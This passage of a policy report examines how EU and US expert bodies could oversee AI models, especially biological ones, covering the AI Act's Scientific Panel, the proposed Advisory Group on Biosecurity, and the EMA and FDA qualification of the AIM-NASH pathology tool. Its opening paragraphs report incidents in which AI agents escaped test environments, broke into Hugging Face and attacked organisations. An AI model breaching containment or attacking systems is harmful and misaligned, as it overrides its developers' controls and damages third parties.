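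Her concern about cybersecurity followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents left their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models attacked three organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

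The European Commission reports that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the special meeting on 9 October. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

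In August, before the special meeting, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office asked these questions on the experts' advice, but the article probably combines two rounds of questions. The Commission's own account is safer to rely on.

That account mentions no alert, vote or rapporteur. The panel seems to have influenced an investigation by suggesting questions to an AI Office that wanted them. This is much quicker than the formal routes, but it depends on the AI Office's goodwill. The formal routes will matter more when the panel wants to examine a model that the AI Office would rather leave alone.

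By late November 2026, the European Commission had not announced any qualified alert. Neither its page for the panel, last updated on 5 November, nor its report on the panel's 23 November meeting mentions one. The panel may have sent an alert in confidence, since the AI Office does not have to publish them. More likely, the panel had not yet needed to send one, because it was less than six months old and already working with the AI Office on the most urgent incidents.

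In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If so, the Commission had not yet used its powers of evaluation or correction against either company.

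An open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet, had already called for tougher enforcement. According to Uuk, the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with the Act's other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check the computation and test results that providers report. The confusion over how much computation went into ESM3 is a good argument for such checks. If a provider made a similar mistake or deliberately understated the figure, the AI Office might never examine the model.

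Formal proceedings could test whether the Act applies to a model that a company has not yet released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question about models that escape from testing. Some legal experts cited in Punto Informatico's report think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during tests but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

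The answer will also affect biological models, because companies may test them for months before release. A biological model could contribute to harm without escaping, for example if a laboratory built one of its designs and had an accident. It is unclear whether the official's interpretation would cover that case, since the model would never have left the company's computers.

At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with four other areas. The European Commission also invited members to propose topics for discussion with the AI Office. A member worried about a particular biological model could raise it there without first winning 31 votes.

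## Biosecurity advisers in the European Union and the United States

The European Commission chose the Scientific Panel's members mainly for their knowledge of AI. On 16 December 2025 it proposed a second group focused on biology, the Advisory Group on Biosecurity, which would have up to 25 members and could issue warnings about AI models that the AI Act does not cover. EU lawmakers can still change or reject the proposal. The United States has had biosecurity advisers for about two decades, but they advise agencies that have no general power to license or block a biological AI model.

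### The Advisory Group in the Biotech Act

The group is a small part of the European Biotech Act, which consists of a regulation and a companion directive. The Act is mainly industrial policy. The European Parliament's official summary, *European Biotech Act*, describes a sector with more than 900,000 jobs that is slow to turn good science into products. The Commission's health department led the drafting, according to the Commission staff paper *European Biotech Act* (2026). The digital department, which includes the AI Office, only took part in the coordination.

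Most of the chapter on misuse concerns physical goods. The proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, lists "biotechnology products of concern" in an annex. Sellers would have to check each customer's identity and reason for buying a listed product, refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. Benchtop machines that make DNA would have to screen for dangerous sequences. National inspectors could make test purchases, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. These rules matter for biological AI models because anyone who designs a virus on a computer still needs materials to build it.

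Article 52 would create the Advisory Group to give the Commission independent scientific advice on biosecurity risks, including those from AI models used in biology. Its members would advise on changes to the annex and on audits of sellers. They would also monitor what the models can do "throughout their life cycle", help write guidance for developers, and bring together scientists, companies and security officials.

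The Commission would appoint "globally leading independent experts" for their knowledge of biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. This could ease two of the Scientific Panel's staffing problems. A virologist who had never worked on AI could probably join, since the four fields seem to describe the group as a whole rather than each member. Article 52 also sets no nationality quotas, so the Commission could appoint several American or British specialists, whereas the panel has room for only one more member from outside the European Economic Area.

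The rules on independence are less developed. Members would have to be impartial and objective, but Article 52 does not repeat the panel's ban on ties with AI providers. It leaves selection to the Commission's general framework for expert groups. That framework requires people appointed in a personal capacity to declare their interests, a weaker safeguard than a ban. A biologist with a consulting contract from a company that sells a protein model might therefore become a member, though the Commission should not involve her in alerts.

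### Models inside and outside the AI Act

If the AI Act covers a worrying model, the group would inform the Scientific Panel, which could then send a qualified alert to the AI Office. If the Act does not cover it, the group would send its own qualified alert to the Commission and the member states. To act, the group would need only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the model poses "biological systemic risk".

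The second route is the main novelty and is aimed at the gap that Hopkins had pointed out a month before the proposal. Unlike the panel, the Advisory Group could issue an alert about a small model that only predicts immune escape. It could also issue one about a model that falls outside the AI Act because a university built it solely for research. The alert has to name a contact point for the model's "developer", a term that applies whether or not anyone has placed the model on the market.

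However, Article 52 awkwardly defines the group's subject as "AI models as described in" the AI Act when they have biological applications. The AI Act defines only general-purpose models, so a developer could argue that narrow models fall outside the group's remit. This reading is unconvincing, because the alert for models outside the AI Act would then cover almost nothing. The AI Act also mentions other AI models, though only to exempt those built for research. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by referring to any AI model used in biology.

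"Biological systemic risk" also needs its own definition. If the Advisory Group used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, no narrow model could qualify. The sensible alternative is to define the term by the scale of the possible harm, as Pannu and colleagues do when they prioritise pandemics.

ESM3, whose status Qureshi and colleagues examined because the AI Act's wording is ambiguous, shows how the two routes could conflict. If the Advisory Group became worried about the model, its members would first have to decide whether the Act covered it. If they wrongly decided that it did, they would send their concerns to a panel that might reply that it could not act. If they wrongly decided that it did not, EvolutionaryScale could argue that the alert was invalid. The group would do best to send the same evidence by both routes and let the Commission decide which law applied.

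An alert from the Advisory Group would need fewer people than one from the panel. The group could send one by formal decision or on the initiative of at least half its members. With all 25 seats filled, 13 members would be enough. If the Commission appointed 24 members, 12 of them could send an alert even if the other 12 objected, whereas the panel always needs more than half. A formal decision might need even fewer votes if the group's rules counted only the members present.

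The Advisory Group would also have less freedom to stay silent than the panel, which "may" issue an alert, because the group "shall" issue one whenever it has reasonable grounds. In the Global Risk Index described earlier, RAND and its partner rated 13 biological tools Red. If the group treated a Red rating as reasonable grounds, it might have to begin its work with about a dozen alerts. That many alerts on old models would waste officials' attention, so the group would need a standard for reasonable grounds. A rating based on published descriptions should lead the group to look more closely, but it should issue an alert only after specialists have examined the model itself or good test results.

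### What an alert would lead to

Under Article 53, an alert from the group would oblige both the Commission and national governments to take "appropriate measures" to control the risk. This is a stronger duty than the AI Office has after an alert from the Scientific Panel. But Articles 52 and 53 do not give anyone powers like those in the AI Act to investigate or restrict models that the Act does not cover. The fines in the misuse chapter would not help either, because they punish breaches of duties, and the chapter places no duties on AI model developers.

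Article 53 also mistakenly refers to an alert under Article 52(3)(d), which is about dialogue and international cooperation. The alert is in Article 52(4). A court would probably understand what the drafters meant, but lawmakers should correct the reference before a government uses it as an excuse not to respond, because the duty to respond is the main thing that gives the alert any force.

Suppose a university laboratory posts the weights of a small model that predicts which mutations help a respiratory virus evade immunity. The model does one task, nobody sells it, and the AI Act does not apply. The Scientific Panel could do no more than write an opinion. If thirteen members of the Advisory Group agreed that the model poses a biological systemic risk, the Commission and 27 governments would receive an alert with the facts and the laboratory's contact details.

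The Commission could ask the laboratory to take the weights down. The laboratory might well agree, since few scientists want to be associated with bioterrorism, but it could refuse. The government that funds the laboratory could attach conditions to its next grant, if national rules allow. The Commission could also propose a new law, which would take years. None of these measures would recover the copies others had already downloaded.

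When a restriction is no longer possible, the Commission's most useful response might be to prepare for the danger. Article 53 mentions "boosting biodefence capabilities" as one way to reduce the risk. If the model is good at predicting immune escape, vaccine developers can use it to find the variants they should worry about, though this would not make the release a good idea.

An alert would be more useful before release, or when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the company could then limit a risky function to known laboratories. The company would still be acting voluntarily unless a national government had its own power to require the limit.

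The Commission could add categories to the annex of products of concern through delegated acts, which change technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure, and the group would advise on these additions. The annex might therefore be a source of binding rules, but it is doubtful that a file of model weights counts as a biotechnology product. The duties attached to the annex also depend on a seller dealing with individual customers. A company that rents out access to a model could check its customers, but such checks could not work for weights that anyone can download anonymously.

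The group would have to monitor models without any right to see them. Article 52 gives it no equivalent of the document requests that a rapporteur on the Scientific Panel can make. This matters less than it would for chatbots, because most biological AI tools are open-weight and members could download and test them. But the group would see almost nothing of the models that drug companies build for their own use. Serious tests would also require laboratories or computing time, which Article 52 does not provide.

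### More data for the same models

The Biotech Act would also help developers train better biological models. Article 33 would give special status to projects that improve datasets for AI in health biotechnology, including data for "large-scale and general-purpose models". If such a project improves an organisation's datasets, the organisation would have to offer the data to universities, small companies and public institutions on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

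This is sensible for medicine, but better data could also give models dangerous capabilities, a problem the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels are meant to address. Article 33 does not give the Advisory Group a role in approving projects. It also has no biosecurity condition of its own, although projects must still meet the Act's general criteria.

The group could fill this gap under its current mandate, which allows it to advise on any biosecurity risk from fast-moving biotechnology. If a project wanted to standardise measurements of how mutations affect the spread of animal viruses, the members could recommend controlled access to those measurements and open access to the rest of the project's data. Advice at that stage would be more useful than an alert after someone had trained a model on the data.

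### Where the proposal stands

The Commission wrote the Biotech Act without an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU law. According to its staff paper, which sets out the supporting evidence, the problem was too politically urgent to wait for one. The paper is dated 26 May 2026, five months after the proposal. About 100 people attended an online workshop on biosecurity, compared with eight at the one on AI and data. The workshops took place between January and March 2026, too late to influence the original design of the Advisory Group.

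National governments have moved faster on the companion directive than on the regulation that provides for the group. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers agreed a position on the directive on 16 June 2026 and then held a first debate on the regulation. In the background note for that debate, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), the Council of the EU asked how to boost health biotechnology. Ireland then took over from Cyprus in steering the file through the Council (Euronews, 2026). There is no sign that ministers have since agreed a position on the regulation.

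In the European Parliament, the health and industry committees share the lead on the Act. The environment committee gave the first opinion, which EU Reporter presents as an early signal in the dispute over an extra 12 months of patent-like protection for some biotechnology medicines. Members have proposed more than 850 changes to the draft report, as one batch in the Publications Office of the EU's *AMENDMENTS* is numbered 603 to 857. The public arguments have been about parts of the Act other than the Advisory Group, and no rival design for the group has attracted much attention.

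Parliament adopted a position on genetically modified microbes in November, according to *GM microbes* (2026), a report by Save Our Seeds, a campaign group that opposes weaker controls. Negotiations with the Council were due to begin on 7 December. The rules on microbes are in the directive, so Parliament's position does not advance the Advisory Group, which cannot start work until Parliament and the Council agree on the regulation.

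### The National Academies and the "if-then" strategy

The United States has no counterpart to the Advisory Group's alert. Its most detailed official advice on biological AI models is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study published in March 2025 by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit institution that advises the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked for the study.

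The committee found that AI tools could already help design fairly simple biological structures, such as toxins, but that no available tool could design an entirely new virus. It saw a lack of suitable data as a major obstacle. It also stressed that someone who has a design must still make it in a laboratory.

Part of the assessment was soon outdated, because later in 2025 researchers reported the bacteriophages they had designed with the Evo models. This shows why findings about current tools need regular review. The researchers had started from a well-studied family of phages, so their result does not show that AI can design a new human virus.

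The committee had anticipated this problem and recommended an "if-then" strategy for deciding in advance which scientific developments should trigger more scrutiny. If somebody collects a certain dataset, agencies should watch for a certain capability, and if a model acquires that capability, they should watch for a certain output.

Suppose a laboratory is about to measure how thousands of mutations affect the ability of an animal virus to infect human cells. An agency could plan its response as follows, with invented numbers:

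1. If the laboratory completes the dataset, then the agency tests new models every three months on measurements that nobody used for training.
2. If a model's predictions reach a correlation of 0.7 with those measurements, compared with 0.4 for older models, then specialists test its design ability on harmless proteins.
3. If 20 of 50 harmless designs work, compared with five of 50 from older models, then the agency asks the developer to keep the weights private and asks vaccine researchers to examine the likely variants.

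Because the plan starts with data, it would catch a small model that the 2023 order's computation threshold would have missed. It also saves the agency from having to run design tests on every new model.

It has two weaknesses. Someone has to notice the dataset, which is easy if the government paid for it but hard if a company keeps it secret. The steps may also not come one at a time, since a laboratory could publish its data, a trained model and the weights on the same day, before the agency had run its first test. The agency should therefore agree on release conditions for the most sensitive data when it funds the experiment. The third step is only a request, because the agency has no general power to stop a developer from publishing a model.

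### American commissions, committees and boards

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to advise it on competition and security, and some of the commissioners are members of Congress. The commission's main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, appeared in April 2025 and called for at least $15 billion of federal spending over five years. It also proposed a "Web of Biological Data" to give researchers easier access to high-quality data for AI. Like the Biotech Act, the report treated data as a strategic resource and called for stronger safeguards against misuse.

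The commission influences policy through its access to lawmakers, who can turn a recommendation into a binding rule or a budget. This makes it better placed than a scientific panel to argue for a new legal power. It does not judge individual models, and it is poorly suited to responding to one that a company plans to release next week.

Export controls are one area in which American experts advise an agency with authority over technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Its Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, whose members include people from industry and universities, helps identify technologies that may need controls. The department considers the committee's advice but can reject it.

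These rules can cover biological software. In 2021 the department added controls on certain software for DNA synthesis machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. It could in principle place similar controls on a biological AI model kept on a company's servers. But American export rules generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to use, and most biological AI tools are open-weight. The committee could therefore help control the sale of a private model to a foreign buyer while anyone could still download the weights of a similar public model.

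The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up in 2004, has dealt with the closest historical parallel. In 2011 it reviewed unpublished papers from two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after the scientists revised the papers, the board voted to support full publication, unanimously for the American paper and by 12 votes to six for the Dutch one.

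The American advice did not bind the journals, but the Dutch government required the Dutch team to obtain an export licence before sending its paper to an American journal. The team objected but applied, and the government granted the licence. The case shows that European authorities have sometimes had binding powers over dangerous biological information, even without a special law for it. It also shows that an expert body can change its mind within a few months when it sees a better account of the risks and benefits, which is a good reason to make a first restriction temporary.

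A board of this kind depends on the administration to appoint members and bring it questions, so a government can stop its work without abolishing it. The Advisory Group would be somewhat better protected if the Biotech Act passed, because a regulation would establish it and list its tasks. However, the Commission would still choose the members, and the group could not send many alerts if seats were left empty.

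The American government has turned biosecurity advice into rules mostly through conditions on research funding. A policy from May 2024 required institutions to review certain risky experiments, and the federal department funding the work also had to review the most dangerous ones. The policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models for designing dangerous pathogens or toxins, so a laboratory that needed approval to alter a virus might not need it to train a model that proposed the alteration.

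In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy. The order allowed the government to cut off life-science funding for up to five years when a recipient broke the rules. A new policy on high-risk life sciences research followed in July 2026, so the 2024 wording is now useful mainly as a precedent. Funding rules suit universities, which build most biological AI models and often depend on federal grants, but they have much less influence on a company that pays for its own research.

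### How the two systems compare

The Advisory Group would have the broadest mandate over models and the clearest right to a response. The American bodies have narrower mandates, but some advise authorities that already have usable powers.

| Body | Main task | Access to models | Duty to respond | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group on Biosecurity (proposed) | Advise the Commission and send alerts | No special access | Commission and member states must act on an alert | No new power over the developer |
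| National Academies | Carry out studies on request | No special access | None | None unless an agency or Congress adopts the advice |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Recommend policy to Congress | No special access | None | New laws or spending |
| Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee | Advise on export controls | No special access | Department considers the advice | Export licences, mainly for unpublished technology |
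| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Advise on risky research | Material the government sends it | None | Conditions on research funding |

None of these bodies can order a developer to hand over a model for testing, and the EU and the US have both sought tests elsewhere. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, reports that the EU's AI Office chose it to develop biological threat evaluations after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had given it a similar contract. The advisers could use results from such evaluations, but there may be none for a narrow biological model.

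If a worrying model were open and came from a university with a federal grant, the American funding route might work faster than the proposed European alert. An agency could enforce the conditions of the existing grant while European officials were still looking for a legal basis to act. For a model from a privately funded company, neither system offers much beyond persuasion, but the European alert would at least notify 27 governments of the problem and oblige them to act. An American adviser who found the same model might have to choose between several agencies, each of which could reasonably say the model was not its responsibility.

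### Overlap and delay

Critics can fairly object that Europe already has too many advisers. The Scientific Panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum advise on the AI Act. Besides the Advisory Group, the Biotech Act would create a Steering Group of national representatives and a Foresight Panel to study new health technologies. A protein model that helps design a gene therapy could interest most of these bodies. Its developer might have to answer similar questions several times, and the bodies might disagree about the answers.

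Some politicians worry about bureaucracy in the Biotech Act more generally. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), an Austrian parliamentary press report, describes a debate in October in which one member of the upper house opposed new bureaucratic hurdles and another cited a warning from Austria's federal states that too many powers were moving to the Commission. Neither objection was about the Advisory Group, and the second would be a weak objection to it, because the group would alert national governments as well as the Commission.

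The shortage of specialists is a more serious difficulty. The EU would need up to 25 people for the new group, but it has put only two known biosecurity specialists on its panel of 60. The same experts might end up on both bodies, which would help the two share information but would not give the EU an independent second opinion. Those experts might also not have time to attend every meeting.

The Commission should put more biologists on the Scientific Panel whether or not there is a separate group. Relying on the panel alone would be simpler, but its alerts would still concern only general-purpose models. A separate group makes sense as long as the AI Act leaves out narrow biological models. If lawmakers extended the Act to cover them, the case for two bodies would be much weaker.

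The new Advisory Group need not slow the panel down, because Article 52 does not require the panel to wait for the group before issuing an alert. If the group notices a problem first and warns the panel, the panel would still need 31 votes of its own, so this two-stage route could be slow. But without the group's warning, the panel might never have looked at the model.

Delay is most likely when it is unclear which law covers a model. Lawmakers could give the Commission two weeks to decide, the same period the AI Office has for an alert from the panel, and let the Advisory Group's alert remain in effect in the meantime. They could also let the Commission demand basic information, such as training data and release plans, from the developer of any model named in an alert. Officials could then find out whether the problem was serious before deciding what "appropriate measures" would be.

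## Expert committees that judge medical AI for a stated use

The EU's Scientific Panel had published no opinion on an AI model by early November 2026. Medicines regulators, which have used expert committees for decades, are further ahead. In February 2025, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) finished assessing AIM-NASH, a specialised model that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in drug trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the same tool in December 2025. Both agencies had to decide whether the tool was reliable enough for one stated use, which is an easier question than whether somebody could misuse a protein model.

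### Context of use

A context of use states the exact purpose for which a regulator accepts a medical tool, and the conditions that users must respect. Software might be good enough to help score biopsies in a drug trial but not to diagnose a patient in hospital. A few random errors partly cancel out across the hundreds of patients in a trial, whereas a single wrong diagnosis could mean that a sick person goes home untreated.

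A committee that judges a tool for a stated use assumes that users want it to work for that purpose and will follow the instructions, while an assessor looking for misuse has to assume that some users will not. The two may also interpret the same test score in opposite ways. If a model predicts very accurately how mutations change a viral protein, a committee that advises vaccine developers should be pleased, but a biosecurity specialist may want to restrict access to it.

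### What AIM-NASH measures

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The disease used to be called NASH, hence the tool's name. Drug companies test treatments partly by comparing biopsies taken before and after treatment. A pathologist grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, the "ballooning" of damaged liver cells from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4. The first three grades add up to an activity score, and trials usually admit only patients who score at least 4.

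Pathologists often disagree about these grades. In one study the EMA reviewed, pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation grade to only 45% of slides on average. A drug could therefore appear to work or fail partly because of which pathologists graded the slides.

AIM-NASH, built by the Boston company PathAI, first labels each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, scar tissue or another feature. A second set of models turns the pattern of labels into grades. These models learned from ten expert pathologists. During training, they also estimated each expert's bias, such as a tendency to grade inflammation too high, so that the software could leave it out of its own scores.

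The official sources give different numbers for how many people labelled the training images. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports 76 pathologists and 116,346 annotations. The agency's news release gives 59 pathologists, and Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) repeated that figure. The opinion is the safer source because it describes the training in far more detail.

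### The evidence and the comparison with human readers

PathAI asked the EMA for advice on its plans in 2021 and submitted its results in June 2023. A working party of the EMA's human medicines committee, the CHMP, sent the company two lists of questions and agreed a draft opinion on 31 October 2024. The CHMP approved the draft for release on 14 November, took public comments from 6 December 2024 to 24 January 2025, and adopted the opinion on 27 February. The decision was announced publicly on 20 March, which Reuters reported as the date the committee made it.

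The main study used 1,501 biopsy cases from trials of three drugs. Panels of expert liver pathologists set a reference score for each case, with two experts reading it and a third settling disagreements. Eight other pathologists then scored cases without AIM-NASH, giving each case at least three unaided readings, and six more scored cases with it. The study measured how closely the aided and unaided readers matched the reference.

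It used a statistic called weighted kappa, which counts a two-grade disagreement as twice as bad as a one-grade disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (average gap observed ÷ average gap expected by chance).

If two sets of scores differ by 0.3 of a grade on average, and chance alone would produce an average difference of 0.75, kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.75 = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

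PathAI had to show that aided readers were at most 0.1 worse than unaided ones, even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. The committee had discussed this margin with the company before the study. One reason for accepting it was that pairs of experts had differed by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature.

| Feature | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Kappa without it | Difference (95% interval) |
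|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features. It clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two that pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference to fat and fibrosis. The committee asked what would happen if all the missing scores counted against the tool, and the tool still passed in this study.

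The case also rested on consistency. When three sites scanned the same slides, AIM-NASH gave matching grades 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Pairs of pathologists had agreed 45% to 70% of the time. PathAI had aimed to show agreement significantly above 85%, but did so only for ballooning. When one site rescanned slides on different days, the grades agreed 93% to 96% of the time. PathAI later claimed that the algorithm is "100% repeatable", but this fits only a test in which the company ran it five times, and is a poor guide to its consistency when laboratories handle the slides.

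### Weak points in the file

The committee questioned whether single pathologists were the right comparison. In many trials a panel of three decides the score, and one pathologist using AIM-NASH would replace that panel. PathAI therefore ran an extra analysis against a consensus of several readers. The tool stayed within the margin of 0.1, though its figures were slightly lower than the panel's.

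The EMA was more favourable in its news release, claiming less variability than the current standard of three independent pathologists. The evidence on consistency lends this claim some support, but the main accuracy study did not test it.

AIM-NASH was weaker on early disease. For separating patients with little or no fibrosis from the rest, kappa was 0.497 with the tool and 0.539 without it. The interval for the difference reached −0.129, beyond the margin. This was a secondary test, and under 1% of the cases had no fibrosis, so the study provided little evidence about them.

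The tool was also better than unaided readers at recognising fibrosis of stage 2 or 3 and worse at ruling it out. Many trials recruit patients at these stages, so a trial using AIM-NASH might admit some patients whose disease is too mild. The committee did not decide whether this was a systematic fault.

A separate study tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the software has found each feature. The study formally failed because the result for ballooning fell short of the target. One of the three judges had counted a set of cells as ballooned when the other two judges and the model had not. The committee accepted the shortfall because a pathologist would still read the slide.

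EMA also examined how the software would have changed the results of finished trials. The treatment effect of pegbelfermin was statistically significant with AIM-NASH but not with the original pathologist. In a semaglutide trial, the tool made the effect of the lower doses look smaller. The committee saw no sign of bias, since the changes went in both directions. These reanalyses used the algorithm without any pathologist, so they are weaker evidence about the approved way of using the tool, but they do show that the choice of tool can change whether a trial succeeds.

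### The committee's conditions

PathAI first proposed a broad description of AIM-NASH as an aid for assessing disease activity. The working party negotiated a more exact one, which PathAI accepted in its second set of written answers. Under that description, a single central pathologist may use AIM-NASH to help choose patients and measure results in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The slide images must come from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. The pathologist has to check the sample, look for other disease, and accept or reject each score.

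The CHMP can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in trials within this context of use. The committee later assesses the medicines tested in those trials, so it has good reason to be careful. Its opinion does not remove any duties under the AI Act or the EU's rules on medical devices.

Pathologists rarely overrule AIM-NASH, because a pathologist who differs from it by one grade is expected to accept its score. If they differ by two grades or more, the slide goes to a second pathologist. In the main study, one-grade disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and larger ones in under 2%.

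Review by a pathologist raised the algorithm's kappa by at most 0.017, for fibrosis. For inflammation, kappa was 0.416 for the algorithm alone and 0.419 with a pathologist. Pathologists who used the tool also agreed with one another almost perfectly, but a rule that makes them accept the same score would produce agreement even if the score were wrong.

A one-grade error can matter because some MASH trials count a one-stage improvement in fibrosis as success. The committee defended the rule as a way to reduce individual bias, and the accuracy figures support it on average. It also advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the software's scores for the rejected slides. Regulators who want human review to catch a model's errors should still measure how often it does, not just require a signature.

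### What happens when the model changes

The opinion covers AIM-NASH in its "locked" state, meaning that the model no longer learns from new data. The committee encourages improvements to the model, but PathAI and its customers have to account for them. The EMA's news release, however, gives the impression that nobody may modify the model.

The EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that uses a later version of the tool must document every change, however minor, when it applies to sell its medicine. If PathAI makes a major change, or many small ones, it may need to have the tool qualified again. The committee recommends discussing this beforehand, because a single drug application is poorly suited to reviewing a largely new model.

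If PathAI wanted AIM-NASH to work with another company's scanner, it would have to validate the new scanner and probably return to the committee, even if the model's weights stayed the same. The context of use names only the Aperio AT2, and PathAI's own rules list equipment changes as possible major changes. A fix to how scores appear on the screen might need only a short test and a note in the next drug application.

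PathAI also plans to monitor the tool in trials, especially for the mild cases that were scarce in its data. EMA warned that a model can get worse without anyone changing it, for instance when laboratories adopt new methods or trials recruit different patients. It found no established framework for handling this. All the validation data came from the United States, so the committee recommended including pathologists from elsewhere in any future study.

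### The American decision on the same tool

The FDA qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, a little over nine months after the CHMP did. It was the first AI drug development tool the agency had qualified. FDA (2025) describes much the same arrangement, with pathologists responsible for the final interpretation.

The FDA concluded that pathologists using AIM-NASH were about as close to the expert consensus as individual pathologists were. This conclusion is more modest than the EMA's claim about reduced variability and closer to what the main study tested, but it leaves out the gains for inflammation and ballooning. PathAI (2025) went further than either agency and called the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", a claim based on the extra analysis in which AIM-NASH scored slightly lower.

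FDA staff made the American decision, while a committee with a member from each EU country adopted the European one. According to 2022 slides by the FDA's Bandukwala, the American process has three steps: a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full package of evidence. The context of use guides the work from the start but can change along the way.

According to PathAI, drug companies can now rely on the tool in their US applications without resubmitting the evidence for it. This saves them more work than the European opinion does if the model has changed since the EMA reviewed it. But the exemption would make little sense for a substantially altered model, because the FDA would not have seen evidence about the altered version.

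The FDA has also accepted a letter of intent for a model closer to biology, an AI-driven "digital liver" that predicts whether a drug will injure the organ. This first step in a related programme lets the developer proceed, but the agency has not yet found that the model works. If the FDA qualifies the model, the decision will concern drug safety and will not show whether the same methods could help design a toxin.

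### The Digital Health Advisory Committee

AIM-NASH gives four grades that can be compared with a pathologist's. But a device built on generative AI may give a different answer each time for the same input, and its maker may not control the underlying model. The FDA created the Digital Health Advisory Committee to advise it on digital technologies, and made generative AI the committee's first topic.

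The cardiologist Ami Bhatt chaired the committee's meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024 in Gaithersburg, Maryland. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024) lists the agency's commissioner and the head of its device centre among the speakers. The FDA broadcast both days and invited written comments from the public. The committee's recommendations do not bind the FDA, but the agency generally follows those of its advisory committees, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2024).

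According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the agency asked for advice on testing devices before they go on sale, managing risk, and monitoring devices afterwards. The question about testing arose because the general-purpose models inside these devices change over time and device makers may know little about the training data, as Mondaq's *FDA Sets Date for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) explains.

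A device might draft a diagnosis with another company's language model. If the device maker tests it in March and the other company updates the model in June, the March results may no longer apply, even though the device maker has changed nothing. A lock like the one on AIM-NASH would solve this problem only if the device maker could insist on keeping the old version.

Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) reports that the members recommended how the FDA should review and regulate such devices. They did not vote on a particular product. The law firm took the meeting as a sign that the agency might need additional controls covering a device's whole life. The consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that current requirements were too weak and asked for stricter ones.

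In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that also covered their whole life cycle. It came so soon after the meeting that the agency had probably written most of it beforehand, so it is weak evidence of the committee's influence. The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Narrowing the subject was sensible because it is hard to give useful advice about every medical use of generative AI at once.

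In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. They include a clear context of use, expertise from several disciplines, performance tests that match the risk, and management of a model throughout its life. The principles are not binding and set no pass marks, so somebody still has to choose a figure such as the margin of 0.1. Their purpose is to make evidence about medicines reliable. They could help a company that uses a protein model to produce such evidence, but they offer little guidance on keeping the model from people who want to cause harm.

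### What could work for biological models

Advisers on biological models could follow the EMA's practice of agreeing on an exact question first. "Is this protein model dangerous?" has no clear answer, so the Scientific Panel could instead ask whether a specific version of a model, used by a trained virologist with public data, predicts immune escape better than the best older public model. The AI Office and the panel could agree on the wording before any testing, much as the working party and PathAI did.

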